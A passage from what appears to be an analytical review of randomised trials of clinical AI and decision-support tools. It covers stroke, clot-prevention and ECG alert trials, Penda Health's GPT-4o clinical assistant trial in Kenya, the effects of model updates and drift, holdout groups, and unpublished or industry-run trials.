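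Staff knew which hospitals had the system, which could have affected the count of events. When a patient's weakness gets worse a week after a stroke, a doctor has to judge whether it is a new stroke or the old one progressing. A doctor who believes in the software may lean towards the old one. The software could also raise the count by drawing attention to small new strokes on a repeat scan.

Recording death from any cause requires no such judgement, but the reported result for deaths changed between a conference report and the final paper. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported from the conference that 3.0% of patients with the system had died within 12 months, compared with 3.5% of those without it (p < 0.001). In the final paper, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths. The p-value for vascular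 events also rose, from below 0.001 to 0.01, so the conference analysis may not have fully accounted for clustering.

The disability figures are the hardest to reconcile with a large benefit. At three months, 11.8% of patients with the system needed help in daily life or had died, against 9.6% of the others, according to 2024 conference results reported by NeurologyLive. After adjustment, the odds were 24% higher with the system (interval 3% lower to 59% higher). Ten fewer vascular events per 1,000 would reduce disability only slightly, so a clear improvement was unlikely, but the raw difference was 22 more disabled or dead patients per 1,000. This difference may be due to chance. Hospitals with the system may also have enrolled patients with worse strokes, since staff knew their hospital's group when they asked patients to take part.

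In *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported randomising 80 hospitals, but three of them are missing from the published result. Three hospitals are too few to explain the main finding unless they were very unusual.

The researchers consider the system promising for regions with few resources, but they did not test it in the places with the fewest. The trial excluded rural hospitals and those with fewer than 20 suspected strokes a month, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*. Doctors at the participating hospitals already delivered about 90% of recommended care. The system might do more where that figure is lower, if patients can get the scans and drugs it recommends.

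### Blood clots and heart tracings

A trial of advice on preventing blood clots in hospital also found a large benefit that its process measures do not fully explain. The review *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* summarises this trial of 19,785 patients by Huang and colleagues. The software recalculated each patient's risks of clotting and bleeding every six hours, or whenever staff entered new information, and texted doctors about high-risk patients. Clots were 46% less common with the software, a fall of 0.23 percentage points, but patients were no more likely to get preventive treatment or to get the appropriate kind.

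Treatment did change in other ways. Mechanical prevention became 24% more common and the intensity of drug treatment rose by 9.7%, so doctors may have treated the same number of patients more thoroughly. There were also few clots. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages imply roughly 27 clots with the software and 50 without it, which is compatible with a true reduction of 20% or of 60%. The Nashville trial in children found no reduction, but its advice led to treatment in only one in thirteen high-risk stays.

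Software can also find patterns in heart tracings (ECGs) that doctors overlook. In the Taiwanese trial of warnings about high-risk ECGs, the death rate was 17% lower among all patients and 31% lower among those the software flagged. Both reductions would occur if just over half of the control group's deaths were among flagged patients and the alert made no difference to anyone else. A useful alert would produce this pattern, but the overall reduction was only just statistically significant.

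The Taiwanese alert helped doctors find weak hearts but made little difference to how many patients died. The trial may have been too short for treatment to reduce deaths.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide much of Kenya's primary care and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them a tool called AI Consult, which uses an LLM to check their work during patient visits.

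Korom and colleagues report that the clinician types the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines into separate fields. Whenever the clinician moves on from a field, the record system sends the LLM everything entered so far, without the patient's name or contact details. The LLM's instructions include a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good responses. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

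Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In early tests, the LLM ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. In another version, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the LLM checked the next field while it was still half-finished and issued another red alert. The team also had to stop the LLM from issuing a red alert whenever the notes lacked some detail of the patient's history, because clinicians would have begun to ignore the alerts. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because even a more carefully reasoned comment is no use if it arrives after the clinician has decided.

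In the randomised trial, which ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the LLM and 51 to work without it. Treatment failure within 14 days, a composite outcome ranging from unresolved symptoms to death, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the LLM (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjusting also for age, sex, diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience gave a similar odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Both intervals include 1, so the tool may have made no difference.

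### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the LLM. This can happen when one group has more of its patients at clinics where failures are common, as in this invented example:

| Treatment failures | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 400 (5%) | 44 of 1,100 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
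| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) |

The LLM lowers the failure rate by one percentage point at each clinic, but seems to raise it overall because most of the patients in the LLM group are at clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this error.

The imbalance in the example is realistic. At Penda's Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 trial patients saw a clinician with the LLM and 401 saw one without it. Eight of the 16 clinics had more LLM patients than control patients, and they treated 70% of the LLM group but 32% of the control group.

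Differences between clinics could explain the whole gap between the raw and adjusted results only if the failure rate at those eight clinics were about 2.6 times the rate at the other eight. That is a big difference within one network, though the clinics may serve different kinds of patients. Differences between clinicians may also contribute, because a few busy clinicians with many failures can raise the raw rate for their whole group, and the statistical model gives them less weight. A table of failures by clinic and group would show how much each explanation matters.

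The adjusted estimate is the better one, but it is less reliable than the size of the trial suggests. The average clinic had about six clinical officers and 12 treatment failures, so one unusually careful officer could change a clinic's comparison. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the LLM, but their statistical model makes the clinics look more alike by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the average when the clinic has little data.

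### Patients left out after randomisation

Of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented, the main analysis covers 9,347. The other 1,244 (12%) dropped out of it for these reasons:

| Reason | Patients | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician had not consented to the study | 570 | – | – |
| The patient saw clinicians from both groups | 306 | – | – |
| The patient saw several clinicians from the same group | 254 | 130 | 124 |
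| The researchers could not reach the patient afterwards | 90 | 61 | 29 |
| The researchers could not find the patient's record | 13 | – | – |
| The patient withdrew | 11 | 4 | 7 |

Leaving out the 570 patients is unlikely to favour either group, because their clinicians were not part of the trial.

The 560 patients who saw more than one clinician are a greater concern. Some saw a second clinician only because a shift ended, but others came back for a review, and a clinician may also have asked a colleague about a difficult case. Such patients are probably sicker than average. If 8% of the 560 had a treatment failure, the analysis left out about 45 failures, compared with the 196 it counted. The LLM could also have influenced who was excluded, for example if a red alert prompted a clinician to consult someone else.

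Agweyu and colleagues call the main analysis intention-to-treat and write that it kept patients whose clinicians came from the wrong group, but their flow diagram shows that the 306 were excluded before the analysis. They say they excluded the 254 because of possible confusion about the patient's group, but that reason does not fit either, since each of these patients saw clinicians from only one group. The two groups lost almost equal numbers this way, which is reassuring, but the researchers could have avoided the problem by counting every patient in the group of the first clinician the patient saw.

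They also lost touch with twice as many patients in the LLM group as in the control group. This probably matters little, because even if one in ten of those patients had a treatment failure, that would add six failures to the LLM group and three to the control group.

### Better notes, but not clearly better decisions

The clearest benefit was in the clinicians' notes. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations without knowing which trial group each came from. With the LLM, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as an improvement in clinical decisions, but the LLM may have written some of the text that the panel rated.

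If decisions had improved, specific ones should have improved as well. The trial measured several, and the LLM group did no better:

| | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
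| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Chance could explain all of these differences, and most of the samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, the results make it doubtful that the better ratings mean much better treatment.

The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests why. The doctors rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians must have followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of these, so most of the unjustified responses seem to have come from following only part of good advice.

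This review covers only cases in which the LLM raised a serious concern, so it can't show how often the LLM gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

Running the tool cost about four cents per patient, and visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the LLM (interval 4 to 25 cents), although both groups prescribed antibiotics about equally often to patients with a fever. Clinicians with the LLM may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers decided on this comparison after the trial and looked at several types of medicine, so the saving needs confirmation. The figure also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

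Better decisions might not have changed the main outcome much. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves. Penda's usual care was also good. Korom and colleagues report that earlier fixed-rule reminders, along with other quality-improvement efforts, had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%. An LLM may help more at clinics without such a programme.

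### The earlier study in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues had already compared clinicians with and without AI Consult in a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study drew attention as evidence that LLMs improve care, and its results seem at first to conflict with those of the trial.

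Both studies found better notes, and neither found a significant difference in patients' health. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the group without it.

The treatment errors that reviewers found were also only loosely related to recovery. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 72 per 1,000. If that is a 13% reduction, reviewers found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet fewer than 5% of patients seen without the tool said they were not feeling better. Many of the errors, such as an unnecessary medicine or a missing plan for a return visit, must have made no difference within the follow-up period. Some could still matter later, since unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria,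 a harm that neither study could measure.

After an initial period in the earlier study, Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and its effect on errors then grew. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement, because they wanted to know how the tool works in routine care. That may be one reason clinicians fully followed so few red alerts.

Earlier use of the tool may also have reduced the difference the trial could find. Penda introduced a first version in February 2024, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda later gave the second version to half of its clinicians for the quality-improvement study. Among those clinicians, the share of visits in which the LLM's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they learned to avoid the problems it flagged. Some of them probably joined the trial's control group a few months later and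 kept these habits. A trial in clinics that have never used an LLM would avoid this problem.

The people running the studies also had different interests. Seventeen of the earlier study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the LLM. Researchers outside both organisations led the trial, but two of its authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

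### Other language model trials, and tests on written cases

Few other trials have randomised the use of an LLM in live care. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, which tested a chatbot that helps when patients move from primary care to a specialist and a chatbot for primary care. They also cite a small Japanese trial in which an LLM drafted notes for clinicians to check. The notes were better than those that clinicians wrote alone, but the LLM did not advise on treatment.

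Far more is known about how LLMs affect doctors' answers to written cases. In these trials, doctors read about a patient, some with an AI tool and some without, and researchers mark their diagnoses and plans. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* is an example from outside the LLM literature, in which general practitioners assessed cases with no tool, a simpler automated tool or an AI prototype. Both tools led them to choose the right strength of statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in more cases. Neither tool significantly changed their prescriptions of aspirin or blood pressure drugs. They made slightly fewer correct referrals with the AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

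A vignette trial needs only a few dozen doctors and can finish in weeks, so it is a good way to compare two displays or two models before a live trial. But a written case already contains the facts an LLM needs, while a clinician in Nairobi has to ask the right questions first and type in the answers. The clinician may also have other patients waiting, or a patient who has already heard a different plan. Penda had to redesign AI Consult because of the second problem, which no test on written cases would have revealed.

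## Does a result still hold after the algorithm is updated or moved?

The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then GPT-4o, the model the trial tested, was out of date. OpenAI reports that its o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of answers to medical questions. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and filter out more unsafe advice, so they call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what LLMs can do.

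Most of the red alerts were sound, but clinicians fully followed only one in five, so a better model might not have changed the result much. A newer model could still help by flagging dangerous plans that GPT-4o marked with a green tick.

Many trials take longer than Penda's. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that planning, enrolment, analysis and publication can take several years, and by then the model may need refitting and retesting.

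### Three kinds of change

A new version of the algorithm changes which patients trigger a warning. It can also change how clinicians respond. If it raises fewer false alarms, they may start to act on warnings they would once have dismissed.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations, treatments and ways of recording data change even if the software does not. A model's AUROC may not reveal the resulting errors. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model built on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients will need a bed. Over the next six years it ranked patients slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.875 against 0.860. But its forecast of the number of beds needed, almost exact at first, was off by an average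 of 7.4 beds a day. A sepsis alert with the same fault would still rank the sickest patients first, but it would fire at the wrong level of risk, so staff would get too many warnings or too few.

A trial result may not hold when the tool moves to another hospital, because the same alert threshold can catch a different share of cases there. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's newer sepsis model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, but 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though both had already tuned the model to their own patients. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

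A hospital that copies only the software from a successful trial may get much less of the benefit, because staff support can matter as much as the software. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* (Xie, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 30 American children's clinics. A template in the record prompted clinicians to counsel parents on storing guns safely and to give them a free cable lock. Clinicians did both at 22% of visits with the template alone, and at 49% where the clinic also had help putting it into practice.

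A new site can measure for itself how often the advice changes treatment. In the earlier sepsis example, clinicians would have given antibiotics anyway at 700 of 1,000 first triggers, the advice prompted them at another 100, and treatment saved 5% of those 100 patients, or five lives. At a second hospital, a silent run might show that clinicians already act in 800 cases, and a small randomised pilot might show that the advice adds only 40. If treatment still saves 5%, the tool would save two lives per 1,000 triggers. The hospital has to take only the 5% from the original trial, and that is the figure it would find hardest to measure itself.

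### What an old trial can show about a new version

If a trial stored the algorithm's inputs, researchers can run a new version on every patient's data. Where both versions give the same advice, the trial has already compared showing that advice with withholding it, so researchers need new evidence only where the versions differ.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* describes BRIDGE, a trial design for updated algorithms. Researchers reuse records from the earlier trial for patients whom both the old and new versions flag, and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags. The overall effect is the average of the effects in these two groups, weighted by their size.

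How many fewer new participants a trial needs depends on how much the old and new versions agree, which varies widely. An older sepsis model with fewer inputs had picked out 65% of the cases that a new model rated in its top 5%. The overlap was 47% for two models that predict breast cancer from mammograms, but 2.5% when the older model was trained to rate breast density instead of cancer risk. In a simulated trial of extra MRI scans for high-risk women, the 47% overlap cut the number of new participants from 20,392 to 10,889 and saved about $2.9 million in scans.

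Data from an earlier trial can be validly reused only if the patients, the outcome, the treatment and clinicians' willingness to follow the advice have stayed the same. Even then, the old results may overstate the benefit, because developers are more likely to keep improving a tool whose first trial went well, and some of those trials went well by chance. If half of the patients in a new trial come from such a trial, the new estimate includes half of that error.

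BRIDGE assumes that clinicians respond to the same advice in the same way, whichever version gives it. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow trust to vary. They ask how good or bad the results of an untested version could be, given an old trial and three assumptions:

- **More accurate models do no harm through trust.** For the same patient and the same advice, the outcome is no worse when the advice comes from a more accurate model.
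- **Silence is neutral.** A patient who triggers no warning fares as they would without any algorithm.
- **The outcome has limits.** In a group of 100 patients, for example, between 0 and 100 can die.

The hypothetical trial below compared showing an old version's advice with hiding it. Two new versions, A and B, are more accurate than the old one. A drops some of the old warnings, while B keeps them all and adds others.

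| Patients per 1,000 | Deaths, advice hidden | Deaths, old version shown | Possible deaths with A | Possible deaths with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flagged by all three versions | 17 | 13 | 0 to 13 | 0 to 13 |
| 40 flagged by the old version and B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 100 flagged only by B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 to 100 |
| 800 flagged by none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 38 | 33 | 21 to 34 | 8 to 123 |

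Version A is more accurate than the old version, so among the 60 patients it still flags, there would be at most the 13 deaths seen with the old version. The 40 patients it no longer flags would get no advice, so the estimate of their deaths comes from the group whose advice was hidden. Version A would therefore lead to at most 34 deaths, at least four fewer than with no tool, though possibly one more than with the old version. A real trial would have to widen this range to allow for chance.

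The range for B is too wide to be useful because nobody in the trial saw a warning about the 100 extra patients. If researchers also assume that a warning never harms the patient it concerns, at most ten of the 100 would die, and B's maximum falls to 33. Chen and Oberst mention this assumption, but the unexplained deaths in the Yale kidney trial are a reason not to take it for granted.

A trial can refute the first two assumptions but can't prove them. If the absence of a flag doesn't influence doctors, patients whom the old version did not flag should die at the same rate in both groups, as they do here (18 of 900). A higher rate in the shown group would suggest that the absence of a flag had falsely reassured doctors. To check the assumption about trust, researchers need to test two versions that differ in accuracy and compare patients who got the same advice from each. Chen and Oberst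 therefore recommend testing several versions at once, although each extra version needs its own clusters.

The simulation also shows why a hospital shouldn't simply install the most accurate version. One version was correct for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, but survival was 48% with the first and 71% with the second. Many of the more accurate version's warnings were for patients doctors had already recognized as being in danger.

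These methods suit a warning that either appears or doesn't, but they are harder to apply to an LLM such as Penda's. Researchers could run a newer model on the stored notes and compare its green, yellow and red signals with GPT-4o's, but both models may give a red alert and recommend different drugs. And once a clinician has edited a note in response to GPT-4o's first alert, the later notes from that visit are no longer the ones the newer model would have received.

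### How a useful tool spoils later checks of its accuracy

An algorithm that works can seem to be failing, because a prevented case looks like a false alarm in the record. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 40 are heading for septic shock, and the algorithm misses another 20 patients who are too. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of those 40 cases, which then look like false alarms.

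| | If nobody acts on the warnings | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Shock cases that the algorithm had flagged | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Unflagged patients who avoid shock | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

Only the last row stays the same, provided the tool affects care solely through its warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a tool that raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the first figure look about 65% lower than it was, and the second about 40% lower.

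Retraining a model on data from patients whose care it influenced can harm later patients. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with high scores take aspirin, so fewer of them develop the condition. A model refitted to their records would underestimate the risk for similar women, who might then not be given aspirin.

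A prediction can instead make itself come true when it leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without it, so a model retrained on their outcomes puts their chance at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them by risk as well as before. It also shows that if predicted risks match observed ones both before and after launch, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. Accuracy after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool helps.

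Statistical corrections are meant to add the prevented cases back. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients get it because of the tool. In the example above, this would restore the missing 20 cases. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the data about why doctors treated some patients and not others. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which uses the TREWS sepsis tool as its example, proposes measures that do not depend on how often doctors treat, but these need similar assumptions.

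### Keeping a small group without advice

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by continuing to withhold the advice from a small random share of patients. These patients' records show how often the predicted event occurs when no warning influences care, so the hospital can use them to check and retrain the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the hospital has to create this group deliberately. Patients whose doctors saw a score and decided not to treat cannot replace it, because the score influenced that decision.

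If a hospital group has 10,000 first triggers a year and hides 5% of its warnings, 500 patients go without one. If 40% of them develop the condition, the margin of error for that rate is about four percentage points, which is good enough to notice a failing model. The sample is far too small to measure the effect on deaths. With mortality of about 8%, a year's data would measure the tool's effect only to within 24 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the tool prevents five deaths per 1,000, hiding those 500 warnings would result in two or three more deaths a year.

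Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding this harm can be worse, because an inaccurate model then affects everybody. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the total harm from their method grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. If it grew at that rate, the harm per person would be half as large in a population eight times the size. Small hospitals would therefore gain by sharing one such group.

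Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, find that withholding scores from some patients to provide data for retraining a model is defensible only for some tools. One is SPARRA, a Scottish score that tells family doctors which patients risk an emergency admission in the next year, because the harm from a missing score is not immediate and is unlikely to be large. They call doing the same with Epic's sepsis model "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", with or without consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are vulnerable. Asking for volunteers would not work even for SPARRA, since volunteers differ from other patients and would bias the retrained model.

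The argument Chislett and colleagues make against equipoise leaves out tools whose benefit is unknown. They argue that a tool either works, so withholding it is wrong, or doesn't, so nobody should use it. But the studies of Epic's model described above measured its accuracy, not whether it saves lives, so withholding its warnings in a properly supervised trial seems easier to defend than Chislett and colleagues allow. Their objection becomes much stronger once a trial has shown a benefit. A hospital can then randomise patients between the old and new versions so everyone gets some advice, but the data will no longer be free of the tool's influence.

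### Four ways to plan for updates

The simplest plan is to freeze the version, as Penda did, so that it is clear what the trial tested. However, the paper dates that version's release to May 2025, and enrolment began on 22 April, so either the date is wrong or the model changed during the first weeks. Freezing suits a short trial better than a three-year one, in which doctors may end up using a version known to be inferior.

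Researchers can instead specify the permitted updates in advance. A protocol might allow them to reset the threshold every six months to keep the number of warnings steady, but not to add new inputs. The trial then estimates the effect of the tool together with its rules for updating, which is closer to what a hospital will use. The FDA already accepts similar plans for AI devices, called predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer that states what it may change and how it will verify the result can make those changes without a full new application. However, verifying that an update is more accurate doesn't show that it helps patients more.

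A platform trial can add new versions of an algorithm and drop old ones under one protocol, with a shared control group. *Platform trials* explains that this takes less work than running a separate two-group trial for each treatment. The best-known example, REMAP-CAP, tests pneumonia treatments such as antibiotics and steroids, and has covered 66 interventions and randomised about 14,000 patients. In a platform trial of algorithms, researchers should compare each new version only with control patients from the same months, because care changes over time. They would also have to allow for habits clinicians had formed with earlier versions, and fund the trial's staff and software for years.

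A hospital can keep randomising after it has adopted the tool. NYU Langone randomises the wording and design of its alerts. Its three rounds of tests on the smoking alert took only eight months because they measured clicks and orders. Testing whether an update saves lives is much harder, because the gain over the previous version is usually smaller than the gain over no tool. If the tool prevents five deaths per 1,000 patients and the update prevents one more, a trial of the update needs about 25 times as many patients as a trial of the original tool against no tool. Few hospitals could run such a trial for every update, so it makes sense to reserve them for versions that flag many patients whom no earlier trial covered.

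## How much trial evidence is there, and what is missing from it?

Researchers have run well over a hundred randomised trials of AI in medicine, but few test advice based on a patient's record, and fewer still measure whether patients live longer or avoid serious illness. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, found 39 trials up to July 2021. A later systematic review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), found 86 up to November 2023. About four in five of those 86 reported a benefit, but about six in ten ran at a single site, and more than 30 tested gastroenterology software, mostly for detection during colonoscopy.

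Four reviews from 2026 cover later trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) counted trials on heart disease and stroke. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) included conventional software as well as AI. Taj and colleagues looked for live use of AI advice in general adult medicine, and Ceccarelli and colleagues looked for AI anywhere in health care.

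| Review | Searched up to | Randomised trials | Found a benefit | Ran at more than one site | Measured patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | April 2026 | 31 | 22 | 18 | 3, as the main outcome |
| Munoz and colleagues | November 2025 | 10 | 8, on a process measure | – | 2 found fewer deaths |
| Taj and colleagues | May 2026 | 6, plus 3 studies without randomisation | 5 | 2 of the 5 that enrolled patients | 2, as a main outcome |
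| Ceccarelli and colleagues | January 2026 | 54 | 40 | – | 51, by a broad definition |

The 51 trials in the last row include some that measured only diagnostic accuracy or whether patients took their medicine. Ong and colleagues were stricter, putting 12 trials under "patient's health and behaviour" but counting only three whose main outcome was death, a new vascular event, or the return of an irregular heartbeat. Two of these are the Taiwanese trial of ECG warnings and the Chinese stroke trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II.

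The success rates are high in good part because many trials measure outcomes that are easy to change. AI saved time in all six cardiovascular trials that measured how long a procedure took. When Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of software that reads scans, major events such as heart attacks and strokes were 26% less common with the software. GOLDEN BRIDGE II supplied 93% of the patients, so the pooled result adds little independent support for that trial's findings. The result also loses statistical significance if any one of the three trials is left out.

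The reviews don't report how many tools ran inside the record system, but the closest figures suggest that only a small minority did. In Ong and colleagues' review, four of the 31 models used structured data, such as health records or questionnaires. Two of the four were used in primary care to detect atrial fibrillation or identify patients who needed treatment for it, and neither showed a significant benefit. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified ten of their 54 tools as clinical decision support. Their results for the wider group of 15 prediction and decision-support trials are unreliable, because the counts (11 positive, three neutral, one mixed and one negative) add up to 16, and their descriptions of the trials support only about eight clear successes. If eight is right, about half the trials in this group succeeded, compared with 74% of all 54.

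### Why the totals are hard to compare

The reviews use different definitions of AI. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* found 65 trials of prediction tools up to October 2020. Lam's team found fewer trials nine months later, but 37 of the 65 tested traditional statistical models. Han's team left out simple linear risk scores. Taj's and Ceccarelli's teams excluded software that follows fixed rules, and Taj's team rejected 32 studies because the system was not AI.

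The SCREEN sepsis trial and the kidney alert trials used fixed rules, so a count of AI trials omits some of the largest tests of showing and withholding advice. This omission matters for judging whether advice helps, because a doctor who sees a warning may not know or care how the software produced it. Counts of AI trials also include many that have little to do with advising clinicians. Of the 54 trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review, 22 tested chatbots and other adaptive tools, mostly for patients, with aims such as quitting smoking or easing back pain.

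The totals can't be added either, because three of the six randomised trials in the internal medicine review also appear in the cardiovascular one. The reviews also miss some trials. Ceccarelli and colleagues extended their search more than two years past that of Han's team but found 32 fewer trials, and they describe only seven on colonoscopy. Taj and colleagues do not list CONCERN, the trial of an early-warning score based on nurses' records, perhaps because it included some intensive care units. The review of 274 trials of algorithmic advice is much larger, but it includes experiments outside medicine and tests on written cases.

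Patient totals can also be misleading. Ong and colleagues' trials include 1.69 million patients, but 92% of them were in one British trial of AI stethoscopes, which found no significant change in new diagnoses of heart failure.

The growth in trials is clearest for generative AI, because a single review applied the same rules to every year. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found two trial reports from 2023, eight from 2024, 39 from 2025 and 25 from roughly the first three months of 2026. All but one of the 74 tested an LLM, but only 14 concerned clinical decision support. Seventeen used written or standardised cases, and the median trial had 100 participants.

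### Trials that never report

Many completed trials have no public results. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, followed studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register. Of 74 randomised AI trials that finished before 2021, only 27 (36%) had disclosed results within three years, 23 of them in a journal. The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because the researchers counted only papers that cited the registration number and mentioned AI. The problem extends beyond AI. The researchers cite an older Spanish study in which 31% of the trials approved at one hospital had appeared in a journal within three years.

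Missing trials distort the evidence if their results differ from the published ones, which is likely because researchers and journals have more reason to publish successes. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and half find a benefit. If journals publish 40 of the successes but only 14 of the failures, a reviewer will find 54 trials, 74% of them positive, which is what Ceccarelli and colleagues found. Nobody knows how many failures are missing from the real literature, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often such tools work.

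Maru and colleagues report that 31% of trials with more than 1,000 participants were published in a journal within three years, compared with 17% of smaller trials. *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI* identified 485 completed trials on the register in December 2023, and 51 that their organisers had withdrawn, suspended or ended early.

Researchers can also report results selectively within a published trial. Taj and colleagues found that the team that ran the Taiwanese trial of alerts for weak hearts had redefined the main outcome, changed the follow-up period, and updated the public register only after data collection ended. The team may have had a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the original outcome would have shown a benefit. The reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias.

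Commercial products have even less public trial evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, 12 to a published paper and three to a study of patient outcomes. The title overstates the gap, because the search for trials followed links in the FDA's summaries and would miss a trial that a university ran later. Since 78% of the devices are for radiology, the figures provide little evidence about software that reads the patient record.

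### Who runs the trials, and who is in them

Companies developed 21 of the 31 tools in Ong and colleagues' review, and industry sponsored 32 of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. Without being dishonest, a developer can choose an outcome measure that favours the tool, a weak comparison or a hospital where the tool already works well. University researchers who test their own algorithm face similar temptations and have a career interest in the result. These figures show how common the conflict of interest is, but not how much it changes results. Measuring that would require comparing developers' trials with independent trials of the same tools.

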